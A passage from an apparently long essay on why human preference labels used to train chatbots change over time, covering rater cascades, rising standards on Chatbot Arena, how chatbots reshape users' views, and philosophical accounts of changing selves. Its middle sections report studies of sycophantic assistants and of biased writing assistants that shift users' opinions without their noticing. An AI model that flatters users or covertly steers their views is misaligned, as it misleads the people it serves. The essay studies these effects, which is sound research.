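The men seem to have told the researchers what they really thought but rarely told one another. Another survey supports this: men who rarely discussed the topic with friends and relatives misjudged support far more than men who discussed it often. But the researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after correcting their beliefs, so the correction may have persuaded a few opponents as well as freeing supporters to act. What counts as support also depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely repeated the result with students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects families.

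### Why public opinion can shift suddenly

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple model of how small differences between people can produce very different crowds. Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. If $F(x)$ is the number of people with a threshold of $x$ or less, and $n_t$ people have acted so far, then the number acting at the next step is

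$$n_{t+1} = F(n_t)$$

The process stops when the number of people speaking up no longer changes. Suppose 100 parents in a town all privately think that 12-year-olds shouldn't have smartphones, but nobody says so. Their thresholds for speaking up are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The parent with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the parent with a threshold of 1 to speak, then the parent with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are speaking.

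Suppose a second town is identical except that one parent's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The parent with a threshold of 0 speaks, but everyone else needs to hear at least two speakers first, so no one else speaks. The average threshold is 49.51, compared with 49.5 in the first town. All 100 parents in both towns hold the same private opinion, but a survey of what they say in public would find 100% support for waiting in the first town and 1% in the second.

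In the model, public opinion can also change quickly while private opinion stays the same. If one of the two parents with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly bolder, support in the silent town jumps from 1% to 100%. A false report that two parents have already spoken would have the same effect, because both parents with a threshold of 2 would then join in and make the report true. The Saudi experiments used a true report, but they also relied on people acting differently once they think others agree with them.

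Real groups are less delicately balanced than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In the silent town, one outburst from any other parent would start the cascade. If each of the 99 silent parents had a 1% chance of an outburst in a given week, the chance of at least one that week would be 63%. A gap of one person therefore won't keep a town silent for long, though a wider gap could.

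A sudden rise or fall in preference labels may reflect a change in what raters feel free to say rather than in what they prefer. But speed alone doesn't prove this. American support for same-sex marriage rose unusually fast, and the panel evidence suggests that many people did change their minds.

### Social pressure in preference labels

Votes that raters can see are an obvious source of cascades. Suppose 70% of raters would choose reply A on their own. They vote one after another, see all earlier votes, and give each of those votes as much weight as their own impression. When a rater's impression and the earlier votes balance, the rater follows the impression. If the first two raters choose the same reply, the third is outnumbered and joins them, and so does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel and the next two raters start afresh. The probability that the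 group settles on reply B is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.16$$

About one time in six, the labels show an overwhelming majority for a reply that most raters would have rejected. Adding raters doesn't help, because later raters only copy earlier ones. If 101 raters voted independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Developers can stop raters from seeing each other's votes, but some preference data come from forums where everyone sees them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. If two comments would have scored 20 and 22 on their merits, an early up-vote that raised the first score by 25% would reverse the preference label. Meetings where raters discuss their disagreements carry a similar risk. In a study of 58 people that Franzen and Mader describe, 38% changed their opinion on a local political issue after a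 group discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read arguments against their view.

Written guidelines also act as norms, because they tell raters what the developer approves of. Even a short prompt can affect labels. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the researchers drew attention to its dialect. If a developer rewrites its guidelines between 2022 and 2026, raters can all change their labels at once even if their own views stay the same. The smartphone example rules this out because the instructions didn't change, but we can be sure of that for few real datasets.

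Raters may also fear losing work. Suppose a vendor compares each rater with the majority and stops giving work to those who often disagree. Raters then earn money by predicting the majority, unlike the students in Bern, who earned it by resisting a mistaken group. A rater who prefers the permissive reply but expects most others to choose the restrictive one has a reason to choose the restrictive one too. If raters misjudge one another as badly as the men in Riyadh did, most of them could give a label that few of them believe.

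Changing standards of offensive language make these problems harder to untangle. For much of the twentieth century "queer" was chiefly an insult. Activists began to reclaim it in the late 1980s, and many people now use it to describe themselves. Labels that treat the word as a slur will therefore be wrong for much of its current use. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Thiago Dias Oliva, Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes scored tweets by prominent American drag queens with Perspective, a tool trained on people's labels to estimate how toxic a text will seem. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

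Old labels could produce this result, but so could recent labels from raters who don't know how drag queens joke with one another. The study compared groups of speakers rather than the same raters at two dates, so it can't show which explanation is right. To find out, a developer would have to ask raters inside and outside the community to relabel the same old tweets. It would also help to ask each rater whether the tweet offends them and whether they think it would offend most people. A rater who has merely learned that a word is now acceptable may change only the second answer.

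### Comparing private and public answers

To find out whether social pressure is affecting labels now, the developer can vary the pressure. In the smartphone example, the developer randomly divides the 2026 raters into three groups. One group answers alone and anonymously. Another is also anonymous but first sees a set of votes that favours the restrictive reply. A third sees no votes but answers under their own names, knowing that the employer will read the answers and favours caution about phones. The results might look like one of these rows:

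| Likely explanation | Alone and anonymous | Anonymous, sees votes | Named, employer reads answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters learn from others' votes | 64% | 58% | 64% |
| Raters seek approval or hide their view | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| Raters held the new view before they arrived | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The percentages are the shares who prefer the permissive reply. Each group needs about 1,000 raters, as in the test of the school ban.

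The developer can question the named raters again a week later, this time anonymously, to help tell whether they hid their views or came to accept the group's. If their support for the permissive reply returns to 64%, they were probably hiding it. If it stays at 58%, the pressure may have changed their minds, or they may remember their earlier answer and want to appear consistent. Some raters will change their answers by chance, so the developer should compare them with raters who answered anonymously both times.

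Some raters won't believe a promise of anonymity, and a list experiment is the safer check for them. But it needs far more people. If the number of items raters support typically varies by about one from the average, the developer needs roughly 5,000 raters for each list to detect that 6% are hiding their view. A list experiment also gives only a percentage for the whole group, so the developer can use it to check a set of labels but not to correct any single label or train a reward model.

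These comparisons can't show whether social influence caused the change since 2022. Raters who answer alone and in private still draw on what they have heard from friends, schools and the news. If 58% choose the permissive reply under all three conditions, they may have worked out the new view on their own or absorbed it from other people.

A private answer from 2026 also can't show what raters privately thought in 2022. The 64% who chose the permissive reply then may have included people who secretly favoured waiting but didn't want to seem strict. If so, and if that pressure has since eased, the fall to 58% has brought the labels closer to what people wanted all along. The developer could rule this out only with private answers from 2022. Asking raters now what they thought then is a poor substitute, because people who have changed their minds may not remember doing so, and some may no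 longer know whether an idea came from a neighbour or a chatbot.

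## How AI systems alter the people who rate them

As of 2026, many raters have used chatbots for years. As chatbots improved, raters' standards may have risen, leading them to reject replies they once accepted. Using chatbots may also have changed what raters want, because chatbots give advice, help people word their opinions and can be more pleasant to talk to than people.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

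Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users who have got used to better models may also be harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two models. The models' names are hidden until after the vote so that reputation can't sway it. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad".

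To rule out changes in the models, Chen and colleagues kept only votes comparing model versions that the makers had published as fixed. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

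The rise was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts, so it does not seem to come only from visitors asking harder questions. On easy prompts in English, the rise was 1.30 points a month. The trend also held for models from different kinds of developer and in the periods between changes to the website's layout.

The remaining possible explanation was that harsher voters had replaced milder ones. Chen and colleagues checked this by following individual voters. Among those active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. However, the site identifies voters by network address, so a university whose students change over time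 could count as one voter. A study that tracked the same known individuals would give stronger evidence.

Meanwhile, the models had improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. To explain this, Chen and colleagues suppose that a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls short of a threshold $r$:

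$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them. If new models raise the quality of answers and voters raise their threshold by the same amount, the overall share of rejections stays the same, but a model that hasn't changed will fall below the threshold more often.

This fits adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. People judge things against a reference point formed by their past experience of similar things. A flat that seemed large to a student may seem cramped to the same person after ten years in a house. Chatbot Arena users' reference point seems to move slowly, since seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make them harsher in the next.

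The evidence that better AI caused the change is indirect. The average quality of models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as boredom with chatbots, could have produced the same trend. The votes also can't show whether people raised their threshold or looked more closely and noticed more faults. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

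### Why comparisons held steadier than ratings

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share showed no trend. Given the margin of error, it could have changed by up to about 2 points in either direction between January and August, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but the site had few votes then, and 92% of the votes in the study are from 2024.

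A comparison needs no reference point from memory, because each answer serves as the reference for the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result. If a rater's standard $r$ lowers the reward of every reply equally, it cancels out of the difference:

$$(q_A - r) - (q_B - r) = q_A - q_B$$

A rater's standard doesn't cancel out when raters judge one reply at a time. Suppose a rater gives a reply a thumbs-up with probability $1/(1+e^{-(q-r)})$, where $q$ is the reply's quality and $r$ is the rater's standard. A reply whose quality is 1 above the standard gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time. If the standard then rises by 0.5, the same reply gets a thumbs-up 62% of the time, and a new reply that is better by 0.5 gets one 73% of the time. A developer who pools thumbs-up ratings from both periods would conclude that the old and new replies are equally good, but raters who saw them side by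 side would choose the new one 62% of the time.

The drift was similar across models, so it can be corrected. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They add that developers shouldn't always remove the drift. If users now need better answers, satisfaction ratings should reflect that.

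Pairwise labels can still change as raters gain experience with AI. The Arena result is about which model answers better overall, and an average over many pairs can hide opposite changes in individual pairs. The two smartphone replies differ more in their advice than in their quality. Standards can also rise unevenly. If raters are used to chatbots that list the risks of a decision, a permissive reply without that list will lose more support than a restrictive reply with it.

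### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

Using AI can also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

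Most of that gap comes from the people who talked to a person. Before the conversation, 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI. Afterward, that share was about 2 points higher in the AI group and about 17 points lower in the human group. Only the difference between the groups is informative, because the wording of the question changed slightly in between, which may have moved both groups, and the comparison had no group without a conversation. The difference shows that people tend to choose the kind of partner they have just talked to, but not that AI attracts them more strongly than other people do.

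Part of the change looks like learning. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who talked to a human found that person much less judgemental than they had expected, but no more supportive. The human partners were strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, so a friend might have done better.

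Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human:

| Conversation topics | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
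|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Every group used the chatbot, so news coverage or other events that month could explain part of the overall rise. The non-personal group is the closest to a control, and its answers hardly changed, so neither the passage of time nor daily use alone seems to explain the rise in the other groups. That rise could still have come from spending a few minutes a day on one's problems, rather than from the AI. To rule that out, the study would have needed a group that discussed personal topics with a person or wrote about them in a diary.

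The groups also differed from the start. Random assignment should have made them similar, and if they were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as 31.6% versus 20.2%. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, so people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial answer, but that can't fully solve the problem if the people who stayed were also the most likely to warm to AI.

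### Flattering and personalised assistants

A sycophantic assistant tends to affirm whatever the user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments in which a single conversation with such an assistant made people's political views more extreme or made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. To look for slower effects, they ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Participants either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant in 12 sessions or used no assistant.

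All participants with an assistant rated how inclined they were to ask it for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 of a point smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, on a seven-point scale. Participants in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent with others, on how well participants felt other people understood them, or on intellectual humility, the willingness to admit one might be wrong.

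The group without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, so it couldn't provide a baseline for the weekly measures. The main comparisons were with the neutral assistant, so they measure what flattery adds to the effects of using AI, not those effects themselves. The dilemmas also involved users who were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery probably matters less in ordinary conversations.

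In another of their studies, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a chatbot on those choices would make it more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 for being too flattering.

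*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant influences users more when it knows more about them, as many researchers had expected. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close users felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted or how comfortable they were asking it for advice. At the first session, users of the personalised versions were less willing to take the chatbot's advice.

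With repeated use, users in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and more useful each day and felt closer to it. By the end, they were more accepting of people who seek care or friendship from chatbots or share intimate things with them. Users of two versions also became less comfortable asking people for advice, but users whose chatbot had a survey profile did not.

Every participant used a chatbot here too, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions five days in a row or from thinking about relationships all week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the survey-based chatbot felt more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test that explanation.

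These trials relied on self-reports. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that people who must use a chatbot on a schedule and know that researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users. Nobody has yet shown that changes of this size last for years.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The studies above measured attitudes towards AI and other people, but experiments with writing assistants show that AI can also shift opinions on unrelated subjects. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey about social media both leaned towards that side.

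*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended the result to other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. On the death penalty, for example, the assistant might suggest text opposing it (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). People's answers in a later survey moved towards the assistant's side, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

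Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, which suggests that people aren't just justifying to themselves what they have written. Reading the arguments doesn't fully explain the effect either, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that similar suggestions shown as fixed text had less influence than suggestions that appeared as participants wrote.

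*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Suggestions draw a writer's attention while ideas are forming, and the writer then builds on them using their own tone and experiences. This resembles query theory, in which the reasons a person thinks of first crowd out later ones. If an assistant suggests "lack of sleep" to a parent writing about smartphones, the parent may never think of the child stranded at the bus stop. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis.

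AI may also influence people who never use it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed transcripts of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They identified words that ChatGPT adds when it edits human writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the usage rates of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" became much more common in the talks than this estimate predicted.

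The use of many other words common in ChatGPT's writing grew by 25–50% a year, though some didn't spread. The rise in "delve" was statistically significant in podcasts about science and technology, business and education, but not in those about religion or sport. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, but that is less likely in podcast conversations. People can pick up a word without changing their opinions, so the study is evidence that chatbots influence how people talk, but not that they influence what people value.

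### From labels to models and back

A developer trains a model on labels, the model influences its users, and some of those users give the next round of labels. This loop can operate even if training gives the model no incentive to influence anyone.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) created one round of such a loop in a laboratory. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified sets as more sad 65% of the time.

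A new group then judged sets of faces with the classifier's help. For each set, they answered first, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, they had learned its bias, and their first answer was "more sad" 61% of the time.

The bias didn't grow when people replaced the classifier in the chain. People learned less from the classifier when the researchers told them it was a person. An accurate classifier improved people's judgements, so the problem came from what the AI had learned, not simply from people's willingness to follow it.

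The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on nearly perfect labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If a model can't find any pattern in the labels, its best guess is always the more common answer. Preference labels are often very noisy, so a model trained on them could turn a slight lean among undecided raters into a firm recommendation.

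A simple model shows when this would change opinion. Let $p_t$ be the share of people who favour the permissive smartphone reply, $m_t$ the share of chatbot answers that recommend it, and $a$ how far people move towards the chatbot between rounds of labelling:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_t + a\,m_t$$

If the chatbot gives each kind of advice as often as people favour it, $m_t$ equals $p_t$ and support doesn't change. But if it always gives the more popular advice, $m_t$ is 1. If support started at 64% and moved a tenth of the way towards $m_t$ each round, it would reach about 68% after one round and 76% after four.

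Support fell in the smartphone example, so this loop alone can't explain the change. If chatbots caused the fall, they must have tended to recommend waiting even though most raters didn't favour it, perhaps because developers' guidelines favoured caution. A developer can check whether they did by asking the chatbots that were popular between 2022 and 2026 the parent's question, if they are still available.

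The face experiment is a limited guide to preference labels. Its question had a right answer, and people who can't see 12 faces properly in half a second have good reason to defer to a machine. They might defer less on questions about their own children. Glickman and Sharot also didn't train a second classifier on the new group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing.

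### Raters who see or copy a model's answer

A shorter version of the loop can occur within a single labelling session. To save time, a developer may show raters a model's suggested label and ask them to confirm or correct it. In the face experiment, people changed their answer 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed with them. In a separate test with no partner, they changed it 4% of the time.

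*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect in labelling work. When crowdworkers were shown a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, their labels shifted towards those suggestions, a bias known as anchoring. If a developer tests the same model against such labels, the model will look more accurate than it is. The study leaves open whether specialists, or people with a connection to the community they are labelling, would be more willing to overrule the model.

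A model's suggestions can also help raters notice what they would otherwise miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), raters labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, such as being female or vegetarian. The labels they applied were usually right, but for many categories they missed about half of the texts that should have had one. The language model caught some of these, including an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. To avoid anchoring raters, the researchers showed them the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. A developer who keeps raters' answers from before and after they see the model's can measure how often it changed their minds.

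Raters may also use AI on their own initiative. Some developers ask for a written reason with each label, and a rater can have a chatbot write it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a chatbot turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually in minor ways. Some paragraphs may have needed no correction, but a developer who treats such paragraphs as evidence of people's reasons could be relying on reasons that the chatbot supplied.

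### Telling learning from steering

A parent may come to prefer the restrictive reply because a chatbot told them something true about phones and sleep, or because they absorbed the chatbot's leaning without learning anything. Similarly, someone may choose AI for advice because the advice is good or because the AI agrees with them.

To separate these explanations, the developer should assign raters to groups at random, since worried parents may be more likely to ask a chatbot and this would skew a simple comparison of raters who use chatbots with raters who don't. For a few weeks, one group would use an assistant that leans towards permissive advice, another would use one that leans towards restrictive advice, and a third would use none. If each assistant moves its users' views towards its own leaning, the raters are following the assistant. If both assistants move raters' views in the same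 direction, the raters have probably learned something that both assistants mention, or have just thought harder about the question.

Raters whose views move in opposite directions could still be learning if each assistant gives good reasons for its side. The developer can check by varying the quality of the reasons, since people who are learning should respond to sound reasons and ignore bad ones. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when it was poorly justified, which suggests that they don't follow it blindly. The developer can then show every rater the best reasons on both sides and ask the question again a few weeks later, without an assistant. A view the rater still holds at that point is more likely to be their own.

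Warning people about the assistant's bias is a weaker test. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, warnings before or after the writing task didn't reduce the shift in attitudes. People may have been unable to undo the influence, or they may have judged the arguments sound despite the bias. The result also suggests that telling raters the truth afterwards may not restore their earlier views, which is a reason to run such trials carefully.

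For choices between AI and people, the developer can vary how useful an assistant's advice is while keeping its warmth the same, and then do the reverse. If only usefulness raises the share of people who return to the assistant, they have probably learned that it helps. If warmth alone has the same effect, they may have learned that the assistant is pleasant company, which is true but is little evidence of how good its advice is. The developer would then have to decide whether the next model should follow a preference for pleasant company.

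## Deciding which changes the data should follow

Whether a chatbot should follow a new preference depends on more than where the preference came from. Suppose the developer in the smartphone example has ruled out the simpler explanations for the fall from 64% to 58%. The raters are the same people, few answered at random, and they give the same answers in private. So some parents who favoured a phone for a 12-year-old in 2022 now favour waiting.

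A developer can know why each parent changed and still not know which answer to follow. Suppose a parent turned against phones after a bad year with an older child. The parent may have learned something about phones that year or may have become needlessly fearful, and the same events fit both explanations. To choose between them, the developer needs a view about which of a person's preferences has authority.

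### The present preference

The obvious answer is to follow what people want now, because they will live with the chatbot's advice and can defend or revise their view when someone challenges it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) gives another reason for doing this when desires rest on value judgements. People can sensibly say that something is true even though they didn't believe it in the past, but not if they don't believe it now. Someone who gave equal weight to their present values and their predicted future ones might have to give what they think worthless as much weight as what they think justified.

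People also ignore old desires that they never judged to be mistaken. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. Few people would conclude that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

But this argument is about how people should treat their own values. A developer is dealing with other people's values, and has no similar reason to assume that the raters of 2026 are right. Parfit also considers the sceptical question of why I should think I am more likely to be right now than at other times. If that doubt is sound, it applies to other people's views as well as to one's own past and future views, and supports giving equal weight to everyone who is equally likely to be right.

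It is also unclear which moment counts as the present. In one of Parfit's examples, a person in March prefers a large reward in June to a small one in May, but by the end of April prefers the small one. A parent might likewise favour waiting when asked a year ahead, but not when asked the week before the child's birthday. Each answer is the parent's present preference on the day they give it.

### The earlier preference

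Promises provide the best case for following an earlier preference. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and to regard him as a corrupted later self if he does. In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that her present husband can't release her from the promise.

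A smoker who asks a friend never to hand over a cigarette is making a similar request, but that case is easier because craving impairs the smoker's judgement, while the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Most people believe that someone in their right mind can always release others from a promise made to them. If a general orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to ignore any later order, the troops should still retreat if the general later orders it.

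Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the story relies on two conflicting principles. If the husband has changed so much that he is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. The wife has lived through the same years and may also have become a different self, in which case her promise no longer binds her. Beck adds that, on this reasoning, her husband's change of ideals may have made her a widow.

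The raters in 2022 didn't ask anyone to hold them to their answers. Many desires also apply only if they last. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually means that they want to if they still feel like it then. An old label is therefore a weak reason to hold someone to an earlier preference. An explicit instruction is a stronger reason, as when a user tells an assistant in January to refuse any request for takeaway food after ten at night.

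### The later preference

A parent who has lived with a child's phone since 2022 knows things they didn't know then. When experience has corrected a mistake, we have good reason to trust the later answer, but people don't always grow wiser. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections from their own work in successive editions. He also points out that anyone who believes a particular future view will be better justified has, in effect, already adopted it. If a later date were enough, we would have to defer to labels from 2030 over those from 2026, even though the 2030 labels don't exist yet. We should therefore trust a later view when the reasons for it are better, rather than because it is newer.

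Expecting to be glad about a choice later can also be a poor reason to make it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she conceives now, she will also love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have given her a different child. Yet she clearly ought to wait. Her later gladness would be sincere and well informed, but she would feel it only because she had made the choice it is supposed to justify.

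### Weighing past, present and future selves

Rather than choose one moment, a person could give some weight to all of them. Richard Pettigrew developed this approach in a 2019 book, written after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child, according to Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). On this view a person resembles a committee made up of their past, present and future selves, and the present self decides on behalf of all of them. Each self gives an option a score $u$, and the present self gives each self a weight $w$. The option's total value is

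$$U = w_{\text{past}}\,u_{\text{past}} + w_{\text{present}}\,u_{\text{present}} + w_{\text{future}}\,u_{\text{future}}$$

Take a teacher who is deciding whether to stay in teaching or change career:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total, equal weights | Total without past self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Change | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

If each self has a weight of 1, staying wins 16 to 14. If the teacher ignores the past self, changing wins 14 to 6. The two options tie when the past self has a weight of 0.8, so a small disagreement about how much the past matters can reverse the decision.

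The result also depends on how strongly each self feels. Two of the three selves prefer to change, so a developer who collected one preference label from each would see a 2–1 majority for changing. Staying wins with equal weights only because the past self preferred it so strongly, and an ordinary comparison doesn't record the strength of a preference. Scores do, but they are comparable only if every self uses the scale in the same way. If the past self had felt the same but given less extreme scores, 8 for staying and 2 for changing, then changing would have won by 16 to 14.

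Pettigrew says the present self should normally give every other self some weight, but can ignore one whose values it finds morally abhorrent. It may owe extra weight to future selves whom the decision will particularly affect, and to a past self whose sacrifices now benefit it, such as the years the teacher spent training. It is also allowed, but not required, to favour selves with whom it identifies more closely.

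In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that this guidance doesn't resolve the hard part of the decision. In one of the book's cases, Fernando can commit 10% of his future pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to his present self, he should commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will later prefer charity. With the same weights, she should choose the portraits. Burri finds it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. The formula allows this, but the decision then depends on a moral judgement made outside the formula.

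Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a different worry, that adding up a person's moments overlooks what makes them one person with a continuing life. But developers already use a crude version of the method. Those who pool equal numbers of labels from 2022 and 2026 give past and present raters equal weight, perhaps without having thought about it.

### What people would want if they knew more

Under idealising theories, we should follow the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his request without helping him. A parent who asks how to get a child to sleep with a phone by the pillow may be making the same kind of mistake.

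Yudkowsky extends the idea to the whole of humanity, as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. Our coherent extrapolated volition is what we would want if we knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people we hope to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree, and would leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the proposal as suitable only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with complicated goals.

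The main objection is that there may be no single informed version of a person to consult, because someone has to decide which features of the real person are errors. Pettigrew discusses a worker who could raise their pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month but cares little about life after retirement. The idealised worker will pay more if that indifference is a failure of reasoning, but not if it is just what the worker values. The order in which people learn things may also matter. A parent who first reads about children left out of their friends' group chats may end up with a different view from one who first reads about sleep, even if both eventually read everything.

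The more the theory improves a person, the less the real person may recognise the result. Yudkowsky calls this "distance" and would have the AI treat distant wishes cautiously. For example, if the distant selves we might grow into would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp now, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason not to destroy any. He sets a stricter limit for everyday life, where a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily accept, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

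A developer can stay within that limit by showing raters sound evidence on both sides, giving them time to think, and asking again. This helps when parents disagree about the effects of phones. But two parents who know the same facts can still weigh independence against sleep differently, and so can one parent at different times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the second case genuine value change, and point out that the parent's later preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

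### Testing whether a change is legitimate

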